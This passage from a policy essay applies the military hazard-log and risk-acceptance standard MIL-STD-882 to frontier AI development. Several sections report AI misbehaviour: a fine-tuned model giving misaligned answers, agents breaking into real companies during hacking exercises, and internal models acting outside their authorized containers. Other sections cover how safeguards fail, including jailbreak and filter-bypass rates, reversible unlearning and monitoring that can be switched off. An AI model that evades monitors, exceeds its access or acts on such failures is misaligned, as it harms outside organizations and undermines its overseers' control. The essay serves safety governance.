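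None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Commerce Department would also be an awkward choice to protect the people exposed to the risk, since its main job is to promote American business. For hazards that arise during tests, the military definition is better than a rule about releases because it requires agreement from whoever is responsible for the people exposed to the test.

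### Whether a veto would stop useful technology

A common objection is that giving exposed people a veto would block technology that most of them would welcome. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that lawmakers in Congress are trying to balance the risk of catastrophe against the concern that burdensome rules could slow innovation or weaken American competitiveness. If an AI system would find a cure that saves 100,000 lives a year, a six-month refusal would lead to 50,000 preventable deaths, which matter as much as deaths in an accident. Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity owe compensation to those the ban disadvantages.

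The objection is decisive against giving every individual a veto but weaker against giving one to a representative, and two nuclear waste repositories provide some evidence. Finnish law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power plant, voted in 2000 to accept a permanent repository for spent fuel, and Finland has since built it. In the United States, Nevada's governor vetoed a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002. Congress overrode the veto within months, but opposition continued and the repository never opened. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that a project can go ahead even when a community has the right to refuse it, and can fail even after a refusal is overruled.

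Eurajoki bore a risk from the nuclear industry but also stood to gain jobs and tax revenue. A military command deciding whether to accept a new aircraft also has both something to gain and a risk to bear. An AI regulator might not. It will refuse too many models if the public blames it for every disaster but never for a cure that a refusal prevented, and too few if its budget depends on fees from approved models. Congress could reduce both problems by funding the regulator from general taxes and requiring it to publish, with each decision, its estimate of how many lives could be lost if it approves the model and if it does not.

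## Keeping a hazard log and deciding when a hazard is closed

A signed risk acceptance is of little use later unless people can find out what it covered and whether the promised safeguards worked. Under MIL-STD-882, programs record this in the hazard tracking system, or hazard log.

### What the log must contain

The Department of Defense requires at least eight kinds of information about each hazard:

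1. The hazard itself
2. The mishaps it could cause
3. The initial risk, the target risk and the risk of each event, such as a test
4. The mitigations that engineers identified
5. The mitigations that the program chose
6. The hazard's status
7. Evidence that the mitigations reduced the risk
8. Every risk acceptance

A contract can add an optional task that gives the log ten more fields. These include the exact hardware design or software release that the entry covers, the person responsible for the next action, and a history of every change to the entry. Under this task, the acceptance record must give the accepting official's title and organization, the date, and the location of the signed document, so the official's name may appear only in the signed document.

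The log must be "closed-loop", a term missing from the standard's list of definitions. In practice, this means that testers check that each mitigation is in place and works, and engineers record the outcome and correct the risk rating. For example, when the generator's braided hoses wore faster than expected, the team had to record the fire's probability as Remote instead of Improbable. The program must also give the government the configuration and documents behind each risk acceptance, and the government keeps them for the life of the system.

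Both the contractor and the government can access the log, and the government has broad rights to use its data. *Hazard Tracking System Requirements and Options* (Thacker, 2012) advises programs to define access and data rights clearly at the start. At an AI company, the builder also accepts the risk, so no outsider has a similar right to read the log. A regulator or independent reviewer would need access to fill the government's role.

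The eight required fields do not include a deadline. Thacker's fuller list adds an estimated completion date, and NASA (2024) requires parts of its Johnson Space Center that keep their own workplace hazard logs to include due dates, closure dates and named assignees. An AI developer should copy this practice, given how long the Osprey's known hazards stayed open.

### Three meanings of "closed"

The standard requires a status for every hazard but does not list the possible statuses. Many logs use "closed", which can hide the difference between three situations:

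- **Eliminated:** The hazard no longer exists, so its probability level is F and no risk remains to accept.
- **Mitigated and accepted:** The hazard still exists. The program has reduced the risk, tested the mitigations and obtained a signature for the risk that remains.
- **Open but monitored:** The program is watching for trends but has not finished dealing with the hazard. It may expose people in the meantime only if the right official has accepted the current risk.

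The Osprey program closed risk assessments once it had mitigated and accepted the risks, whereas in a glossary from the consultancy Chambers, a hazard is closed once someone has verified the recommended risk reduction measures. The word "closed" alone doesn't show whether engineers changed the design or an official accepted the risk, so a developer should use the three longer descriptions instead.

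The log should also record why a risk was accepted. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires each entry either to recommend further action or to record a formal acceptance with an argument that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". A later reviewer can then more easily ask whether a rejected fix has become affordable.

No amount of doctrine, training, warnings, cautions or protective equipment can justify assigning Level F, because these measures leave the hazard in place and rely on people to avoid it.

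A program can stop analyzing some hazards without eliminating them. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) allows this for safety-critical commands on launch projects if a mishap would require at least three independent failures or human errors and someone has verified the controls. It treats a design as unacceptable if one human error could cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. In the hacking exercises of 2026, one misunderstanding about internet access was enough to expose real companies. The exercises would have failed that test if a break-in could have cost $1 million, which is enough for a mishap to count as Critical.

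### What would eliminate the three example hazards

The log entry for outside intrusion concerns an unnoticed internet connection. A developer could eliminate the hazard by running its exercises on machines with no cable, wireless card or other hardware that could connect them to an outside network. A setting that blocks traffic would not be enough, since somebody could change it. Exercises that need the internet have their own entry, which would stay open.

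For the bioweapon hazard, the developer would have to make the model incapable of giving decisive help or make sure that no member of the public could use it, perhaps by withdrawing it from sale. Employees might still misuse the model and thieves might steal it, but those hazards have different sources and need separate entries in the log.

A developer can eliminate the hazard of losing control of an AI system by not building the system, or by deleting every copy before any escapes. Nobody knows how to show that a highly capable system cannot escape while running with broad access to computers, so a developer cannot justify assigning Level F to such a system while it is in use.

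The usual AI safeguards fit into the standard's order of precedence as follows:

| Measure | Closest equivalent | Could it justify level F? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules, or written instructions to an agent | Procedures | No |
| Monitors that alert staff | Warning devices | No |
| Filters that block requests or answers | Engineered features | No |
| Refusal training | Design alteration | No |
| Removing knowledge from a model | Design alteration | Only if nobody could restore or supply the knowledge |
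| Withdrawing a model | Elimination | Only if no usable copy remains |

Refusal training does not qualify a hazard for level F. Level F requires that the mishap be incapable of occurring, and a model that usually refuses to help with weapons can still help. The standard also bans "training" as grounds for level F, but this refers to training people, so a developer could argue that the ban does not cover refusal training, which changes the model itself.

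### How long AI safeguards last

Evidence suggests that safeguards are improving but determined users can still defeat many. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Finding one took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In the 2026 experiment with novices on computer-based biology tasks, roughly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

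Filters add a useful layer of protection. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public challenge, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels. Filters also give no protection when they are off, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were for months in its contractors' chats.

Removing knowledge comes closer to elimination, but how close depends on the method. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a few steps of further training could undo leading methods for making a finished model forget. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had more success by filtering dangerous biology out of the data before training. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing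 material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

Even a model's withdrawal may be reversible. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model that could return to service does not meet the definition of level F, even though the public is no longer exposed to it.

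These results justify a lower probability level for some hazards, but none of the safeguards makes a mishap impossible. The evidence also goes out of date faster than evidence about hardware, because attackers keep looking for ways around a filter. A log entry should therefore give the date of each test, the attacks that testers tried and how long they spent on them.

A developer could also appear to eliminate hazards by writing narrow entries. If an entry covers only version 3 of a model, retiring version 3 eliminates the hazard on paper even if version 4 has the same weakness. To prevent this, the developer could keep a parent entry open until no version in use has the hazard.

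### What AI developers and governments record now

No existing type of public AI record has all eight required fields:

| Record | What it usually contains | Required fields it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Hazards, possible harms, chosen safeguards and test results for one model | Target risk, rejected mitigations, status and a signed acceptance of each risk |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Hazards, possible harms, safeguards, evidence and an overall judgment of risk | Target risk, the status of each hazard and a separate acceptance for each event |
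| Public incident databases | Harms that have occurred and the systems involved | Initial, target and event risk, chosen mitigations, verification, status and acceptances |
| Proposed Defense Department program | Incidents, vulnerabilities and their remediation | Initial, target and event risk, and acceptances |

A system card is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It often has good evidence on what the model can do, but it mainly describes the model at release, so readers cannot follow a hazard from one model to the next. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a hazard log because they come out regularly.

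Incident databases can miss incidents that nobody has disclosed, and they don't record hazards that have never caused one. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on news stories, so it could not have included the 2026 intrusions until someone disclosed them. It also does not list a loss of control that has never happened.

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a Defense Department program to collect AI incident reports from the military and its contractors, as part of the annual defense bill. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), no federal program yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively. The draft covers events in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. One official would manage reporting, tracking, analysis and remediation.

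Including harm that "could" occur is a strength because it covers near misses. The Space and Missile Systems Center counts near misses as mishaps for reporting purposes. An AI developer that did the same would log every time an agent tried and failed to break into a real company's systems.

The draft is weaker on who must report and how they are protected. Its only protection is that a good-faith report will not by itself lead to adverse contract action. Wiley's lawyers warn that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if their reporting duties are broad. MeriTalk reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved a version of the bill that included the program. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

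A separate Senate bill would do more to keep records current. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their earlier submissions were still accurate and complete. The Pentagon would learn about the hazards, but the reporting duties Vincent describes do not require companies to say who accepted the risks.

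### A complete entry for outside intrusion

The following entry is for a hypothetical company that plans 10,000 hacking exercises. It uses the acceptance rules and invented probabilities from earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI agent performs hacking exercises in a test environment with an unnoticed internet connection |
| Causal factors | Staff leave the connection open, and the agent treats a real system as part of the simulation |
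| Mishap and effects | The agent breaks into an outside organization, which loses data and has to repair its systems |
| System and subsystem | Hacking-exercise platform; network isolation |
| Configuration covered | Model version 4.2, agent tools release 17, network settings of March 2 |
| Mode | Test, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking off |
| Requirements | No traffic leaves the test network, and the agent attacks only listed computers |
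| Initial risk | Catastrophic and Remote, which is Serious; recorded as High because the code analysis is incomplete |
| Target risk | Catastrophic and Improbable by March 20; Eliminated by September 1 |
| Event risk | For these 10,000 runs, Catastrophic and Improbable; still recorded as High |
| Mitigations identified | Disconnected machines, a connection check before each run, a block on unlisted addresses, a monitor that halts suspicious runs, clearer instructions |
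| Mitigations chosen | The check, the block and the monitor now; disconnected machines by September 1 |
| Verification | Testers left a connection open 3,000 times in varied ways, and the check caught every one; a capable agent failed to get past the block and the monitor |
| Action person | Head of test infrastructure |
| Acceptance | Chief executive and board safety committee, March 20, for this series only; the cybersecurity regulator concurred on March 18; signed copy in the safety office |
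| Status | Mitigated and accepted |
| History | Opened March 2; mitigations verified March 16; accepted March 20 |

The earlier estimates were one intrusion per 25,000 runs, with one intrusion in 1,000 costing more than $10 million. The chance of a Catastrophic mishap over 10,000 runs is therefore about 0.04%, which is Remote. The 3,000 successful checks show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. A miss rate that low reduces the chance of a Catastrophic mishap to less than about 0.4 in a million, which is Improbable.

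Each change of status needs its own evidence:

| New status | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| Open | An engineer identifies a plausible source, mechanism and outcome, even if no intrusion has happened |
| Mitigated, awaiting acceptance | The safeguards are in place, and people who did not build them have tried to defeat them |
| Mitigated and accepted | The regulator agrees, and both signers then approve this exact configuration |
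| Open again | The agent reaches an outside address, the acceptance expires or the configuration changes |
| Eliminated | The exercises move to disconnected machines, an inspector checks the hardware, and the company dismantles the old environment |

A staff training course, stricter instructions to the agent or a year without an intrusion would not justify marking the hazard "Eliminated". The default High rating gives the company a reason to eliminate it, because every new series needs top-level signatures until the hazard is gone.

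### How much of the log to publish

Publishing the hazard log helps other developers find the same hazards. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Outsiders could also notice that a hazard was missing from the log, or ask why an entry had been open for three years.

But publishing the full log would reveal unfixed weaknesses. The verification field for the bioweapon hazard might describe a jailbreak that still works, and a jailbreak that one company has blocked may work on a competitor's model. If the log entered the training data of future AI systems, they could also learn its contents, including which behavior the monitors fail to catch.

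Software security has a partial solution, in which researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline. Google's Project Zero team normally sets the deadline at 90 days. This approach would suit the outside-intrusion hazard, because a developer can close a network connection and then explain what went wrong. It would work less well for bioweapons, since a developer may never fully fix the weakness and the details could remain dangerous for years.

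A developer could instead divide the log by field. It could publish each hazard in general terms, with its severity, risk level, status, age, and the title of whoever accepted it. It would give the mechanism, configuration and test details only to a regulator and to reviewers with security clearance. For the most sensitive hazards, it could publish only totals, such as the number of open Catastrophic hazards and their median age. Auditors released similar figures for the Osprey, disclosing a decade of delay without giving details that could help someone bring down an aircraft.

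## Accepting risk again when a model or its use changes

A risk acceptance covers one configuration used in one way. Suppose an Army unit moves its diesel generator from an open field into a closed shelter. The generator itself hasn't changed, but its exhaust can now poison the people inside. Under MIL-STD-882, the program must log and rate this new hazard, and the right official must accept the risk before anyone works in the shelter.

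### How safety staff learn of changes

Once equipment is in service, the Department of Defense requires the program office to consider changes to interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, as well as new data on mishaps and the system's condition. Users and missions can change without any change to the equipment, so the program needs a procedure for telling its risk staff. The standard gives the example of including those staff in configuration control, the process for approving design changes.

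Under an optional task, the contractor applies the safety process to every proposed engineering change, temporary or permanent, and to every defect report and request to deviate from a requirement. The contractor also reviews mishaps in similar systems.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is looser. The company can change a safeguard described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks the change and reports it, generally in the next Risk Report. The policy calls for a strong attempt to keep "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes from significantly raising the risk. But a temporary gap can last a long time. The Next Web reported that contractors' chats lacked bioweapon filters for eleven months. Since the 2026 intrusions, Anthropic has been building a form of configuration control to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

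The standard is inconsistent about how much a risk must change before someone has to accept it again. One passage requires a new acceptance whenever evidence shows that a known risk is higher or lower than previously recognized. Another mentions only new hazards and higher risk levels. The Remote probability level is so wide that a Catastrophic risk within it could grow several hundredfold and still be rated Serious. A program that waited for a higher risk level would not seek a new acceptance for that increase. An AI developer should set its own trigger, such as a tenfold increase in risk.

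Event risk also applies to AI models. Events that need their own risk acceptance could include first use by employees, early access for selected customers, public release and the addition of a new tool.

### How a model becomes riskier without new training

A model's abilities and users can change even when its developer doesn't update its weights for months. The following examples are from 2025 and involve models that newer ones have since overtaken, but the same kinds of change can affect any model.

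Better prompting is the cheapest way to improve a model's performance. In March 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The model completed about 40% of the tasks when it had a tool for writing down its reasoning, and more than 55% when it also had better instructions and examples of how to use that tool.

Other tools can improve performance as much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, xAI's Grok 4 answered about 25% of the questions correctly without tools and about 39% when it could run code and search the internet. Memory adds a different danger, because an agent could carry a mistaken belief, such as that the internet is a simulation, into later tasks.

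Several agents working together can also achieve more than one agent alone. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that Claude Opus 4 directing copies of a smaller model outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90% on the company's own research test.

Wider access gives attackers more attempts. In the public challenge to Anthropic's filters, four of 339 participants, or about 1.2%, got past every level. If similar people attack independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11% with ten people and about 97% with 300. A filter that survives a small trial may therefore fail soon after a public release, even if neither the filter nor the model has changed.

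Customers can fine-tune some models by training their own copy further on data they choose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions, so the developer's tests of it would not have revealed the problem.

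Finally, people discover abilities that a model had all along. In May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that the model had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux operating system's kernel without special tools. In a separate test on a known vulnerability, o3 found the flaw in only eight of 100 runs, so a developer who tried a few times could easily have missed the ability.

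### Use inside the company before release

The rule that a risk must be accepted before people or equipment are exposed to it also covers internal use of a model, which exposes the AI company's own employees and servers. Internal use may be the most dangerous kind for loss of control, because internal agents can work on training code and monitoring systems that the public cannot reach.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained and evaluated Model 2 internally without intending to release it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before internal deployment and first tried it in a limited setting with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one for a full Risk Report, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied mainly on tests of earlier versions of the model. Under the military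 standard, an earlier version is a different configuration, so the developer would have to explain why those test results still applied to Model 2.

Monitoring continues after deployment, but it has gaps. Automated monitors check much of Anthropic's internal traffic, and researchers read about 50 flagged transcripts each week. The company acknowledged that some simple methods could turn the monitoring off. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in September 2026 that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year.

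IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it write a risk report arguing that the deployment is safe. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* has already disputed the timing of one risk report, arguing that partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview well before April 7, 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for that model. The military rule would require an official to accept the risk before access began, but it would not require publication by then.

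Employees should also know about the risks of the models they work with. An optional task in the standard calls for procedures to tell operators, maintainers and testers about the known hazards in a test and whether anyone has accepted the risks. An AI developer could give the same kind of information to staff who receive a new model early.

### What triggers a reassessment

Anthropic must publish an analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has assessed publicly, or when it finds that an internal model is significantly riskier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers significant changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights.

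The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, has the widest set of triggers. Signatories run lighter tests at points they define by factors such as time, training compute, user access or the tools available to the model. They must complete a full assessment before first release and, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, before a significant update. Material changes in a model's tools or use can trigger another full assessment, and the most capable models need an updated report at least every six months. Signatories must also review their own safety framework every year, or sooner if an incident or a weakened safeguard casts doubt on it.

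Compute used to play a larger part in Anthropic's rules. Its October 2024 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The 2023 version had set that interval at three months. Anthropic lengthened it after completing one round of tests three days late and concluding that the deadline encouraged rushed work.

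| Trigger | Current rules that use it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capability | Anthropic, OpenAI, EU code | Wider access to the same model |
| More training compute | EU code, as an option for lighter tests | New tools, better prompts and new users |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic, EU code | Changes between two assessments |
| An incident | EU code, MIL-STD-882E | Harm that nobody has noticed, or a first disaster that people cannot reverse |
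| A change in tools or use | OpenAI, EU code, MIL-STD-882E | Abilities that people discover in an unchanged model |

A capability trigger also depends on the choice of test. By one general index, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of Anthropic's other models. On a test of diagnosing past research problems at the company, it scored 62.8%, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Developers could disagree about whether these results show a small step or a significant jump. The safest rule is to use every trigger in the table and reopen an assessment when anyone, including an outsider, presents credible evidence of a new ability.

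### A new browser three months after release

Suppose that on June 1 the company in the example acceptance table released a chatbot that can read search results but cannot act on websites. On September 1, the product team asks to give the chatbot a browser so it can log in to websites, fill in forms and buy things.

Outside intrusion is a new hazard for this chatbot. As with the hacking exercises, the risk defaults to High if the browser could reach valuable systems. The company must also reopen the bioweapon entry, because the model could find missing instructions or order supplies, and the loss-of-control entry, because it could open accounts and rent servers. The reassessment might take three weeks:

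| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product team | Files a change request, while the servers continue to block the browser |
| 2–3 | Chief risk officer's staff | Reopen the affected entries, add new hazards and approve ratings for the test |
| 4 | Model manager | Accepts the risk of a test on copies of websites with no outside connection |
| 5–12 | A separate team | Tries to make the agent break into accounts, order restricted supplies and evade its monitors |
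| 13–17 | Outside reviewers | Check the tests and the safety case |
| 18–19 | Regulator | Agrees or refuses |
| 20–21 | Chief executive and board safety committee | Accept the risk, refuse it or ask for a more limited browser |

Suppose the agent enters one account without permission in 5,000 test tasks. At that rate, a million customer tasks a day would lead to 200 intrusions a day, or 18,000 over a 90-day acceptance period. If one intrusion in 100,000 costs at least $10 million, the chance of at least one such loss in that period is about 16%, which counts as Frequent. The signers could refuse the browser and ask for a version that reads pages but cannot submit anything. That version would be another configuration, so the team would have to run the tests again.

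Customers can keep using the original chatbot during those three weeks if its acceptance is still valid. This company accepts a High risk for at most three months at a time, so any acceptance that began on June 1 is about to expire. The signers would have to renew it at the start of September or restrict the chatbot until they decide.

If the product team had already switched the browser on, staff would switch it off and leave the rest of the product running. Anthropic used a similar partial pause in 2026, when it stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It resumed most of them after adding monitoring but kept some paused until staff could review them manually.

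A newly discovered ability is harder to handle because there may be no feature to remove. The company could block certain requests, limit access to customers it knows, or return to an older model. The Air Force once treated silence as interim acceptance, but an AI developer can often return to an older model within minutes, so silence should lead to restrictions instead. Hospitals and other critical customers would need to know in advance which model they would fall back on.

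In late 2026, leading developers released new models every few weeks. At that pace, a successor might be ready within those three weeks, before the signers had decided on the browser. A company that released a model every four weeks and reported every three to six months would release roughly three to six models between reports.

Developers can do some of the assessment work before a model or its use changes. The EU code lets companies reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. A developer could also test a model before release with more powerful tools than the first product offers, and ask officials to accept the risk for a range of configurations. Adding a browser within that range would then require only a check that the assumptions still held. The range must specify combinations of tools, because an agent that can both read private email and send messages can leak secrets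 that neither tool would expose alone.

If reviews still take longer than the time between releases, unreviewed changes accumulate. The company then has to slow its releases or expose people to risks that nobody has accepted.

### When the weights cannot come back

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. Researchers can then study the model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. But the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Even if it reassesses the risk and publishes a safer version, users can keep the old one. They can also remove its safeguards, train it on new data and connect it to tools that did not exist at release.

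A three-month risk acceptance therefore makes no sense for downloadable weights. Suppose the annual chance of a Catastrophic mishap is 0.05% in the first year, which is Remote, and doubles each year as people find better tools. Over five years, the chance of at least one mishap is about 1.5%, which is Probable, so the risk rises from Serious to High. The developer of a hosted model could withdraw it after the first year, but those who sign off on releasing weights accept all five years of risk at once.

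They should therefore see evidence about the most dangerous version that users could plausibly create. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), tried to produce such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The resulting versions remained below OpenAI's High capability threshold. This was far more informative than testing the model's ordinary refusals, but it could not show what people would achieve with later methods.

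A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for several months. Outsiders would have time to discover abilities and weaknesses while the company could still restrict access. The delay would deny researchers and small businesses some of the benefits, and a rival might release similar weights in the meantime. If one did, the added risk of a second release could be small, but the signers would need evidence that the two models had similar abilities.

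The signers should also require protections that do not depend on recalling the model, such as time for software companies to fix vulnerabilities it can find, or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The developer should keep the weights on its own servers until these protections are in place.
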